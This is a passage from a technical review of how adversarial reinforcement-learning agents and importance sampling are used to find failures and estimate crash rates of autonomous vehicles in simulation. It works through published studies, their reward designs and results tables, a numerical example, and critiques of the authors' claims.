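Most of these studies describe traffic as a Markov game, a model in which several decision-makers act at the same time in a shared environment, step by step. The state s holds the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. At each step the tested vehicle takes an action a₀ and the other road users take a joint action a. The simulator then produces the next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a₀, a), and each side receives a reward. Every player has a policy, and a player's aim is to make its expected total reward as large as possible:

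E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Such games are generally hard to solve, because the best policy for each player depends on the policies of the others. In a safety test, though, the tested vehicle's policy, π₀, does not change. The vehicle can then count as part of the environment, and from the other road users' side the next state has probability

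T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₀(a₀ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₀, a)

where the sum runs over everything the tested vehicle might do. Only one decision-maker is left, so the game has become a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. The tester runs many episodes and adjusts the adversary's policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. This works as a black-box test.

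The simplification requires the software to stay the same throughout, so an adversary trained against one version may work poorly against the next. It also requires the state to include everything that affects the tested vehicle's decisions. If the vehicle remembers a cyclist who has just passed behind a van, it will react differently in situations that look identical to an adversary that observes only current positions.

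In most of the studies, the adversary observes exact positions and speeds, and either controls the accelerator and brake directly or picks from a short list of actions such as "faster" and "change lane left". The studies differ mainly in the adversary's reward. The simplest is the opposite of the tested vehicle's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. Chen and colleagues reject this because the surrounding cars may simply learn to crash into the tested vehicle. A driver who did that would normally wreck their own car too, so real traffic is partly cooperative.

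### Benchmarking against the worst case

Behzadan and Munir do use adversaries that attack deliberately, because they want to measure how a collision-avoidance system copes with the worst opponent that training can produce. They propose three possible goals for the adversary, each with its own reward:

- Hitting the tested vehicle. The adversary earns a bonus for a collision and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the vehicle.
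- Making the tested vehicle hit something else. The adversary earns a bonus when the vehicle crashes and pays a penalty if it is in a collision itself.
- Pushing the tested vehicle onto a path that the tester has chosen, by exploiting the manoeuvres it makes to avoid a collision. The adversary loses reward as the vehicle gets further from that path.

They also suggest measuring how many training episodes it takes for the adversary's policy to settle, which should be fewer if the vehicle is easy to defeat. Other suggested measurements are the time until a collision, the damage to each vehicle, and the number of surrounding vehicles the system can handle before it becomes unsafe.

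Their case study used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and an adversary trained to hit the tested car. One tested car was driven by Olethros, a program that uses model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead from a model of how the car moves. The other was driven by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over 100 runs, the adversary needed 470 training episodes against Olethros and 890 against the neural network. It then hit Olethros after 22.44 seconds and the neural network after 51.31 seconds. Behzadan and Munir conclude that the neural network was more resilient to direct attack.

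The measurements do not all agree, however. The adversary earned a higher total reward against the neural network (15,400 compared with 13,900), which Behzadan and Munir read as a sign of weaker robustness. The adversary eventually hit both cars, so the benchmark mostly ranks them by how long they avoided a collision. Reinforcement learning finds a good adversary but not necessarily the best one, so a better adversary might have hit Olethros in less than 22 seconds. Behzadan and Munir accept that different learning algorithms may give different results, and they recommend using the same algorithm and settings for every system in a comparison.

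### Giving the adversary something to lose

Wachi began from the problem that deliberate collisions teach developers very little. If several cars set out to hit the tested vehicle, it will crash, and nobody will know how to improve it. Wachi therefore gave each surrounding car a destination of its own and combined two rewards:

total reward = personal reward + α × adversarial reward

The adversarial car earns the personal reward for ordinary driving, such as keeping to the road and arriving quickly, and loses much of it in a collision. It earns the adversarial reward for making the tested vehicle fail, and α sets the balance between the two. The car therefore earns the most reward by making the tested vehicle fail while driving normally itself.

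This reward is hard to learn from, partly because the adversaries get no signal about whether the tested vehicle failed until the end of an episode. Wachi spreads the adversarial reward over the steps of the episode, giving larger shares to steps when the adversary was close to the tested vehicle.

With several adversaries, the tester also has to work out which of them caused the failure. Wachi reruns the episode with the tested vehicle and one adversary at a time, and counts any adversary that can cause the failure alone as a contributor. Wachi then tries pairs of the remaining adversaries, then groups of three, up to a limit the tester sets. The number of reruns grows quickly, since ten adversaries form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Wachi considers a low limit acceptable because traffic accidents usually involve only a few cars.

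The last difficulty is that a reasonably good vehicle seldom fails, so nearly all of the adversaries' stored experience comes from episodes without a failure. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Wachi split the buffer into failures and successes and drew a fixed share of each training batch from each part. In a preliminary experiment with simple moving particles, failures made up half of each batch at first and three quarters later.

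The driving experiment was set on a two-lane, one-way coastal road in AirSim, Microsoft's vehicle simulator. The tested car followed a set path and moved away from any car that came too close. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes that ended in failure.

| How the other cars learned | Tested car fails (one adversary) | Adversary fails (one adversary) | Tested car fails (two adversaries) |
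|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Both, with the reward spread over time | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, with contributors identified | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 |
| The same, with a split replay buffer | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 |

The purely adversarial cars failed as often as their target did, which fits Wachi's description of them as deliberately colliding. With the full method, the tested car failed in 78.1% of episodes. The adversary failed in only 2.8%, about the same rate as a car with no adversarial reward. In one recorded example, the tested car hit a rock without the adversary colliding with anything.

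Spreading the reward over time made the largest difference. Splitting the replay buffer without the other two techniques barely helped (8.1%). The gain from identifying contributors is harder to explain, because it appears even with a single adversary, when there is only one possible contributor. Some of the improvement may be chance, since Wachi reports one figure per method and does not indicate how much results vary between training runs.

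Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea with a four-value reward: 1 if only the tested vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. An adversary that deliberately hits the tested vehicle still gets half the reward it would get for making that vehicle crash alone, so it may learn to ram if it can't do the latter.

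### A hundred adversaries for each vehicle

Chen and colleagues tested a car that had to change into the lane on its left within 300 metres and 30 seconds. One other car was ahead of it in its own lane, and two more were at either end of the gap it had to enter. The adversary controlled these three cars as a team. Its nine inputs were the tested car's distance to each of the other three, the speeds of all four cars, and the tested car's heading and position across the road. It could only make its cars accelerate or brake, because they had to stay in their lanes. To make the starting positions realistic, Chen and colleagues drew some of the gaps between cars from a database of everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

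The adversary's reward was

r_adv = −r_ego + β · r_rule

where r_ego, the tested car's reward, was 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a collision, and a tenth of its speed at every other step. The second term, r_rule, was −50 if an adversarial car broke a traffic law. The adversary therefore gained 50 from a crash and lost 100 if the tested car got into the lane. If it couldn't cause a crash, its best option was to block the lane change and keep the tested car slow. With β at its usual value of 1, breaking the law cost exactly as much as a crash earned.

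Chen and colleagues also wanted to find a variety of failures. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually try random actions during training so that they don't settle for the first policy that works. Chen and colleagues left this step out. They trained 100 adversaries from different random starting points against each tested car, and let each adversary settle on the nearest successful policy.

To find which of the 100 adversaries were alike, Chen and colleagues compared the traffic each one produced, because comparing neural networks directly is impractical. They ran each adversary many times, recorded how often each arrangement of cars occurred, and grouped adversaries with similar records. Their grouping method, DP-means, starts a new group whenever a record is too different from all the existing groups. It doesn't require the number of groups to be fixed in advance, but they set the threshold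 for "too different" based on roughly how many groups they wanted.

One study tested two lane-changing programs in the CARLA driving simulator. One followed hand-written rules about how large a gap had to be, and the other had learned by reinforcement learning when to begin a lane change. Both completed more than 99% of their lane changes in ordinary traffic. Against the adversaries, the rule-based program succeeded only 7.1% of the time, but it mostly got stuck waiting rather than crashing, because the cars ahead blocked it while the car behind closed the gap. The learned program, which had succeeded 99.2% of the time in ordinary traffic, crashed in 90.6% of episodes. Sometimes it drove into the cars ahead, and sometimes it stopped although it had enough room.

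The two programs looked equally reliable in ordinary traffic, but the adversaries showed that they fail in very different ways. That is useful to a developer, even though 90.6% is not an estimate of how often the learned program would crash on a real road. The program had trained only in ordinary traffic, and the adversaries concentrated on arrangements of cars that are rare there. The crash rate also depended on how strictly the adversaries had to obey the law. It was much higher when Chen and colleagues lowered β to 0.1, and in some of those episodes the car behind accelerated into the tested car. How much such crashes matter outside the simulator depends on whether people drive like that.

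### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a collision, using a traffic model to discourage strange behaviour. Researchers first developed it for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. The adversary controls each pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the car's measurements of each pedestrian's position and speed, so it can combine unusual behaviour with faulty sensors.

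The reward has three parts:

- In a collision, the adversary receives 0, the best score available.
- If time runs out without a collision, it receives −10,000, minus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- At every other step it receives −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen action and the average action. This distance is a count of standard deviations, extended to several variables at once.

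The large penalty makes a collision the adversary's first priority, and the distance term shows when it is getting closer to one. Once the adversary can cause collisions reliably, it can improve its score only by making the pedestrians and sensors behave more normally. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average keep walking at a constant speed, and chose the standard deviations themselves.

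Koren and colleagues tested a car that used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead, which they had adapted to stop for pedestrians. The car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would find the flaw.

The study compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and runs the simulator forward from the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose each action from the current positions and speeds. A score nearer zero means a more ordinary path to the collision. The figures in brackets exclude small sensor errors that tree search had trouble eliminating.

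| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 (−71) | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre of the lane | 1.85 million | −38 (−15) | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 (−104) | 1 million | −52 |

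Deep learning found collisions that were more ordinary than those found by tree search in all three cases. Koren and colleagues also say that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. That is true for two of the cases, but with the pedestrian four metres away it needed 43% as many. They also multiplied the average step count for one run of tree search by 100, to allow for repeating the search until the tester can be confident in it. With the pedestrian four metres away, a single run of tree search took about 18,500 steps, far fewer than deep learning.

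The collision with a score of −1.7 is the most useful result. The pedestrian did almost nothing unusual, walking on at a steady pace, and the car hit them because its sensing stopped at the kerb. Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest extending its sensing further. They blame the pedestrians in the other two collisions, who turned towards the car, and say that those collisions do not show a designer what to change. They propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of responsibility.

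The score also only roughly approximates probability. Under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assume, one step that is 10 standard deviations from the average is more than 10¹⁹ times less probable than ten steps that are each 1 standard deviation away. But the penalty for the single step is only log 11, or about 2.4, while the total penalty for the ten smaller deviations is 10 × log 2, or about 6.9. The reward therefore favours one sudden, extreme movement over a series of slight ones, and the failure with the best score may not be the most likely one.

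Later work dealt with other weaknesses. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that the neural network had used the simulator's internal state, so the test was not truly black-box, and that testers had to train a new network for every starting position. They built a solver that avoids both problems and used it on versions of the pedestrian crossing that had been intractable. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tends to return unavoidable collisions and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

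### Do learned adversaries find more failures?

Reinforcement learning is only one way to search for failures. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) also covers fuzzing tools, which repeatedly change a scenario and keep the most dangerous versions. These tools are often simpler to run than a learned adversary, so training one is worthwhile only if it finds enough additional failures.

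Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy sampling in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, a short paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. The cross-entropy method didn't need importance weights because it only had to find failures. The adversary drove in front of several vehicles that used adaptive cruise control, and it steered and accelerated using simulated lidar data. It succeeded if two of the vehicles behind it came closer together than a set safe distance while it stayed safe itself. The tests covered a single-lane platoon and a multi-lane highway.

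In the multi-lane tests, reinforcement learning found about 155 failures per thousand simulations, compared with 118 for cross-entropy sampling. In the platoon, reinforcement learning found about 104 and cross-entropy sampling found 528. Chang and colleagues suggest that sampling did better in the platoon partly because its template of manoeuvres suited a single lane. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning needs no template, so it may be more useful when testers don't know what a dangerous manoeuvre looks like.

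The learned adversary's advantage in multi-lane traffic also disappears once time is taken into account. Each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the sampler, so it found about 77 failures an hour while the sampler found about 193. The learned adversary did score better on the severity of its multi-lane failures. It also did better on both measures of variety in the platoon, but on only one of the two in multi-lane traffic.

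In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of search. They first trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and recorded its successful attacks. They then replayed those attacks from new starting positions and speeds, which they chose with a genetic algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. The tested car could still react during the replay. They counted a crash as valid only if the adversary had left the tested car enough distance to respond.

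With 4,000 evaluations each, the combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone. The choice of reward also mattered a great deal. A genetic algorithm that planned the adversary's moves in advance, and so couldn't react to the tested car, found more valid failures than an earlier learned adversary whose reward treated all crashes alike. Learning to react helped only when the adversary was rewarded for the right kind of crash.

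Humeniuk and colleagues found about 200 distinct failures for each of two cars. They translated each failure into a sequence of events, such as "the adversary cuts in, then brakes", and grouped similar sequences. The grouping produced about 12 kinds of failure per car, few enough for an engineer to go through one at a time.

### Repairing what the search finds

If a failure is useful because someone can fix it, the tests should include the fix. In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) alternated between training an adversary to hit the tested car and retraining the tested car to avoid it. Their simulation had only these two vehicles on a two-lane highway, and the adversary started each episode in one of eight positions around the tested car.

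The adversary received a large reward for a collision and smaller ones for reducing the time to collision. The smaller rewards were necessary. With the collision reward alone, an adversary that always started behind the tested car quickly learned to speed up and hit it, but one that could start anywhere learned much more slowly. With both kinds of reward, the adversary caused crashes in 97% of episodes against a rule-based driver and 90% against a learned one.

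They then put the learned driver through five cycles of attack and repair, using three methods. In the simplest, each side trained only against its latest opponent. In the second, each side trained against opponents drawn at random from a pool of all earlier ones. The third also used a pool but chose strong opponents more often, measuring strength with the Elo rating system from chess. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each version of the tested car crashed, averaged over all five adversaries from the same method.

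| Tested car | Latest opponent only | Random choice from pool | Strong opponents favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 64 | 56 |
| After cycle 1 | 58 | 43 | 48 |
| After cycle 2 | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| After cycle 3 | 59 | 45 | 52 |
| After cycle 4 | 66 | 33 | 48 |
| After cycle 5 | 52 | 38 | 58 |

The car that trained only against its latest adversary repeatedly lost its ability to handle earlier ones. After the fifth cycle, it crashed in 20% of episodes against the newest adversary but in about 60% against each of the four older ones. Each repair looked successful when the developers tested it against the failure they had just fixed. A developer who retrains a vehicle therefore has to keep the old adversaries and test the vehicle against them again.

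Random choice from the pool worked best, reducing the crash rate from 64% to 38%. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a 26% reduction in their abstract, but it is 26 percentage points, or about 41% of the original rate. Most of the improvement came in the first cycle, after which the rate fluctuated between 33% and 45%. They measured these rates against their own adversaries, so the figures don't show whether the car also became safer in ordinary traffic. They also counted every collision equally, and say future work should concentrate on collisions in which the tested car is clearly at fault.

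Srinivasan and colleagues followed a similar procedure but retrained the car only once. The retrained car earned more reward and lasted longer against adversaries on a simulated highway, but they don't report how often it crashed.

A repair can also fail because the attacks are too strong. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that if a collision is unavoidable, the tested car receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action was better and may learn to drive timidly everywhere. They retrained a generator of adversarial traffic to prefer attacks that a rule-based expert driver could survive. The number of attacks the expert could not survive fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous, with an average minimum time-to-collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after retraining.

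This kind of repair may also help in ordinary driving. Mei and colleagues used 480 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset, keeping 98 for testing. They report that their method reduced collisions and helped the car complete more of its route in both ordinary and adversarial traffic. It also needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found no loss of performance in ordinary traffic. Its car completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for a car trained with an earlier adversarial method, although their collision rates, 16% and 18%, were too close to show a real difference.

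Some of the apparent improvement may come from more cautious driving. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), training on adversarial failures reduced the failure rate by 30% to 37.5% in scenarios new to the car. But the car's average acceleration there also fell, by 98% in one setting and 131% in another, which the paper attributes to more conservative driving. A car that slows down whenever it is unsure will avoid many crashes in a short simulation, but on a real road it might hold up traffic or surprise the driver behind.

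Hand-written rules are an alternative to retraining against adversaries. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) added rules that limit what a learned controller may do in dangerous situations, and also applied them during training. It then tested the controllers with a kind of adversary that had earlier exposed more than 11,000 collisions in other learned controllers. The adversary drove in front of the tested car and earned more reward as the gap between them shrank. Two neural-network controllers kept a safe distance from all three adversaries trained against them, and the paper concludes that they can be considered safe even in extreme cases. That conclusion is too strong, because a different reward or a longer search might still have found a crash.

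The cars in these repair experiments also drove much worse than any car a company would release. Even after adversarial training, the two cars compared in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* collided in about one in six ordinary scenes. A car like that has many weaknesses that are easy to find, and developers can quickly measure how fixing a few changes its crash rate. With a car that crashes about once in a million miles, an adversary may have to search much longer for each new failure, and developers would need far more ordinary driving to tell whether a repair had made a difference.

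## Using adversarial agents to speed up a crash-rate estimate

Testers can also combine the two methods by letting adversarial traffic cause most of the crashes and giving each episode its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is now the episode's density under the adversarial traffic. Engineers can study every crash, and the weighted crashes still give an estimate of the crash rate.

An adversary used for estimation has to choose its actions at random, with probabilities the tester can calculate, and keep some chance of taking any action in the traffic model that could lead to a crash. If it always cuts in front of the tested vehicle, for example, weighting the results can't account for crashes that happen without a cut-in.

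### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an episode's chance of failure from its starting conditions. Failures were too rare to provide enough training data. Training their simulated humanoid robot had taken about 300,000 episodes, and running the trained robot for another 300,000 would produce only about three falls. The cross-entropy method wouldn't have helped much, because it starts from near misses and they recorded only whether the robot fell.

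They therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same robot, which fell much more often. This needed no extra simulation because the records already existed from the robot's training. The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting situation x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. A version that fails a hundred times as often then provides a hundred times as many examples of failure for learning g. Even a large error in h for the finished version scales all its predictions equally, so it doesn't change which situations look most dangerous. However, the predictor won't identify situations where the finished version fails but the earlier ones did well.

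Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by drawing many random starting situations (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), simulating only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the system failed. In the driving test, a car drove around a randomly generated racing track with no other traffic, and the search chose the shape of the track.

They also used the predictor, f(x), to build a sampler for estimating the failure rate. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the sampler's density, and is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). The square root appears because the same starting situation can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next, through randomness that the tester doesn't control. Suppose two situations are equally common, and the system always fails in the first but only 1% of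 the time in the second. The best sampler chooses the first ten times as often as the second. If it chose the first a hundred times as often, a failure in the second would be so rare and carry so much weight that the estimate would depend on whether one happened to occur.

To run the sampler, the tester draws a situation from the ordinary distribution, keeps it with probability √f(x), and simulates only the situations kept. The tester weights each failure by the average of √f over the ordinary distribution, divided by √f(x) for the situation in which the failure occurred. Calculating that average requires only the predictor, which takes much less computation than the simulator.

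| Task | Plain sampling: episodes | With the predictor: episodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five separately trained systems, and those for estimation are at 95% confidence. The search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor. The gains were much smaller for estimation because a search can stop at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to sample every kind that contributes to the total.

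Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler reached all the important failures, because estimates would have varied wildly if it had badly undersampled any of them. They could check this against reference runs of 5 million plain driving episodes and 20 million plain humanoid episodes. A tester without such a run might get steady but low estimates from a sampler that keeps missing the same failure. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with a failure too rare for plain sampling to find.

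The estimator also helped choose which version to keep. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of one humanoid, saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of plain sampling, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so there was no way to rank them. The version chosen with the predictor-based estimator was less than a third as likely to fall as the one chosen with plain sampling. Choosing the most recent version would not have worked as well, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

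A car company could do the same with its old software versions. An outside assessor usually wouldn't have them, and old versions may be a poor guide if the company has replaced a major part of the software.

### Sampling from the distribution over failures

The adversary in those experiments acts only once, when it chooses how an episode begins. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) use an adversary that chooses what the other drivers do at every step. They try to sample from the distribution over failures, where only episodes that end in a crash can be drawn, each in proportion to its probability in ordinary traffic. They show how to build this perfect importance sampler one step at a time.

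Let v(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in a crash. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance x, such as sudden braking, with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where p(x | s) is the ordinary probability of that disturbance and s′ is the state it leads to. Suppose an approaching driver switches on a turn signal by mistake once in a thousand times, and the tested car then crashes half the time. Without the mistake, it crashes once in 2,000 times. Each possibility contributes about 0.0005 to v(s), so the adversary should make the driver signal by mistake in half of the episodes.

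When the step probabilities are multiplied over an episode, the v(s′) from each step cancels the v(s) from the next. The probability of sampling an episode that ends in a crash is therefore its ordinary probability divided by v(s₀), the crash probability at the start, as the perfect sampler requires.

Corso and colleagues calculated v by dynamic programming, which works backwards from crashes to the states that precede them. This is practical for two cars. They described each car by one of 15 positions, one of 15 speeds, one of two lanes and whether its turn signal was on, giving 900 possible states per car and 810,000 per pair. Five cars would have about 600 trillion, so the researchers paired the tested car with each of the other four, solved the problem separately for each pair, then trained a neural network to combine the answers.

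In their experiments, the tested car turned left from a side road onto a two-lane road. The other drivers mostly followed a standard driving formula, but occasionally braked, sped up, changed their turn signal or changed their mind about turning. The researchers had no data on how often people do these things and chose the probabilities themselves, at 0.1% or 1% per step. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a crash.

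| How the disturbances are chosen | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| All equally likely | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7 | 22.2 |

In one of the five-car crashes, another driver signalled a turn but went straight on, and the tested car pulled out too early. Corso and colleagues describe the improvement over the importance-sampling methods as one to two orders of magnitude. That is true for the cross-entropy method, but the improvement over equally likely disturbances was only three to seven times. However, the crashes from equally likely disturbances involved much less probable behaviour, which would make them less useful for an estimate.

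With exact values of v, every episode that could end in a crash would end in one. The actual figures were 17% and 22%, so the values were probably quite rough. The five-car version also let only one driver deviate at each step, so it could not produce a crash in which two drivers make mistakes at the same moment. Corso and colleagues left estimating the crash probability to future work, so their experiments tested only the search for failures.

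### Changing one vehicle at a time

If an adversary changes the probability of every decision in a long episode with many vehicles, the weights become very unequal, which makes importance sampling unreliable. Plain sampling doesn't have this problem. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a tester can use importance sampling for the few decisions that matter most to a crash and plain sampling for everything else.

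This suits traffic because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. Feng and colleagues note that crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads in 2018. In their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, nearly all vehicles follow the traffic model nearly all the time, and a selected vehicle drives more dangerously at selected moments.

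Liu and colleagues use the same approach in their Driving Intelligence Test, which they propose alongside a Behavioral Competency Test made up of set scenarios. At each step of an episode, the simulator does the following:

1. For each manoeuvre open to each surrounding vehicle, it multiplies exposure by danger. Exposure is the manoeuvre's probability in the traffic model, and danger is the estimated probability that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the tested vehicle.
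2. It adds up these scores for each vehicle. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive normally. Otherwise the vehicle with the highest total becomes the critical vehicle.
3. It gives the critical vehicle new manoeuvre probabilities, which are a weighted average of its ordinary probabilities and its scores, after rescaling the scores to add up to one.
4. It draws a manoeuvre and records the ordinary probability divided by the new one. The product of these ratios is the weight of the episode.

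Exposure times danger is p(x | s) · v(s′) in the formula of Corso and colleagues, applied to one vehicle. But the tester can't calculate the true danger for unknown software, so they have to use a surrogate for the tested vehicle. Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver. Feng and colleagues suggest that test results from earlier autonomous vehicles could also help.

### One episode, worked through

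*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in the traffic simulator of the same name, which the Driving Intelligence Test uses. A car cut sharply in front of the tested vehicle, which braked to a stop. When the road ahead cleared, the tested vehicle pulled away very slowly, and the car behind ran into it.

The probabilities below are invented. At the episode's first critical moment, the car in the next lane has the highest total score, and the simulator weights ordinary behaviour and danger equally.

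| Manoeuvre | Exposure | Danger | Exposure × danger | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Gentle cut-in | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Sharp cut-in | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.3755 | 0.0027 |

The scores add up to 0.0004, so the sharp cut-in accounts for three quarters of the total. Its new probability is half of 0.001 plus half of 0.75, or 0.3755. Ordinary drivers would cut in this sharply once in a thousand times, so its weight is 0.001/0.3755, or about 0.0027.

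Suppose the simulator draws the sharp cut-in and the tested vehicle stops. The car behind it becomes the critical vehicle. That car's driver has an ordinary probability of 0.002 of failing to notice the stopped vehicle, and this is the driver's only dangerous behaviour. The new probability is half of 0.002 plus half of 1, or 0.501, which gives a weight of 0.002/0.501, or about 0.004. At every other step, all the vehicles drive normally and the weight is one. If the episode ends in a crash, it counts as the product of the weights, 0.0027 × 0.004, or about one hundred-thousandth of a crash.

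In 10,000 such episodes, about 1,880 would contain both mistakes. If a quarter of those end in a crash, the tester records about 470 crashes, and the estimate comes to 0.5 crashes per million episodes. Direct calculation gives the same rate, since 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.25 is 0.5 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 2 million episodes to produce one crash.

### When the surrogate is wrong

A human driver would probably have pulled away faster, so a surrogate based on human driving might not flag the car behind as dangerous. The driver behind would then behave normally and fail to notice the stopped vehicle only 0.2% of the time. The tester would expect only about two of these crashes in 10,000 episodes. If the surrogate also failed to flag the cut-in, the crash would almost never appear.

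| Dangers the surrogate recognises | Crashes expected in 10,000 episodes | Weight of each crash | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-in and the car behind | 470 | 0.00001 | 5% |
| Only the cut-in | 1.9 | 0.0027 | 73% |
| Neither | 0.005 | 1 | About 1,400% |

All three tests are correct on average, but with the third surrogate a single test would give an estimate of zero 99.5% of the time and 100 per million nearly all the rest of the time. A poor surrogate therefore increases the variance, and in practice the test usually misses the failure.

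Keeping some ordinary behaviour in the mixture matters for the same reason. Without it, the critical vehicle would never make a manoeuvre to which the surrogate assigns no risk. Any crashes caused by such a manoeuvre would be missing from the estimate, even on average. If ordinary and adversarial behaviour have equal shares, no manoeuvre can have a weight above two, but the limit doubles with each additional critical moment. After ten of them, a single crash could have a weight as high as 1,024. This is another reason to change the traffic only at a few moments.

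Liu and colleagues describe the new probabilities as a weighted average, but their printed formula multiplies the rescaled scores by 3,000. The resulting values would add up to 3,000, so they can't be probabilities. Anyone repeating the test would have to find out which mixture the software uses.

### Training the traffic to reduce uncertainty

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when surrounding vehicles should make dangerous manoeuvres, and with what probability. They didn't reward it for causing crashes. An episode without a crash earned zero, and an episode with one earned

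r = −W_π(x) · W_b(x)

Here W_π(x) is the weight the episode would have under the policy in training, and W_b(x) is its weight under the policy that collected the data. The expected value of this reward is the negative of the mean squared weight of crashes under the policy in training. The mean weighted crash count equals the crash rate under every policy, so the policy with the highest expected reward has the lowest variance.

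A separate policy, which stayed the same throughout training, generated the episodes, so the network could not remove crashes from the data. It could reduce the penalty only by making those crashes more probable. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues instead used the network itself to generate the episodes. The crash rate in the adversarial traffic rose sharply during training, but the final estimate of the vehicle's crash rate was too low.

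The other difficulty was that very few moments in normal driving are relevant to crashes. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. It identifies the critical moments by estimating the chance of a crash within, for example, the next second. Feng and colleagues first tried this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The method removed 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

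Each episode in the main experiment was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the tested vehicle crashed 0.158 times per million episodes, or about 0.6 times per million miles. Crashes this rare made plain sampling much harder than in the I-80 experiment. Feng and colleagues calculated that plain sampling would need 190 million episodes to reach their chosen precision, whereas testing with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

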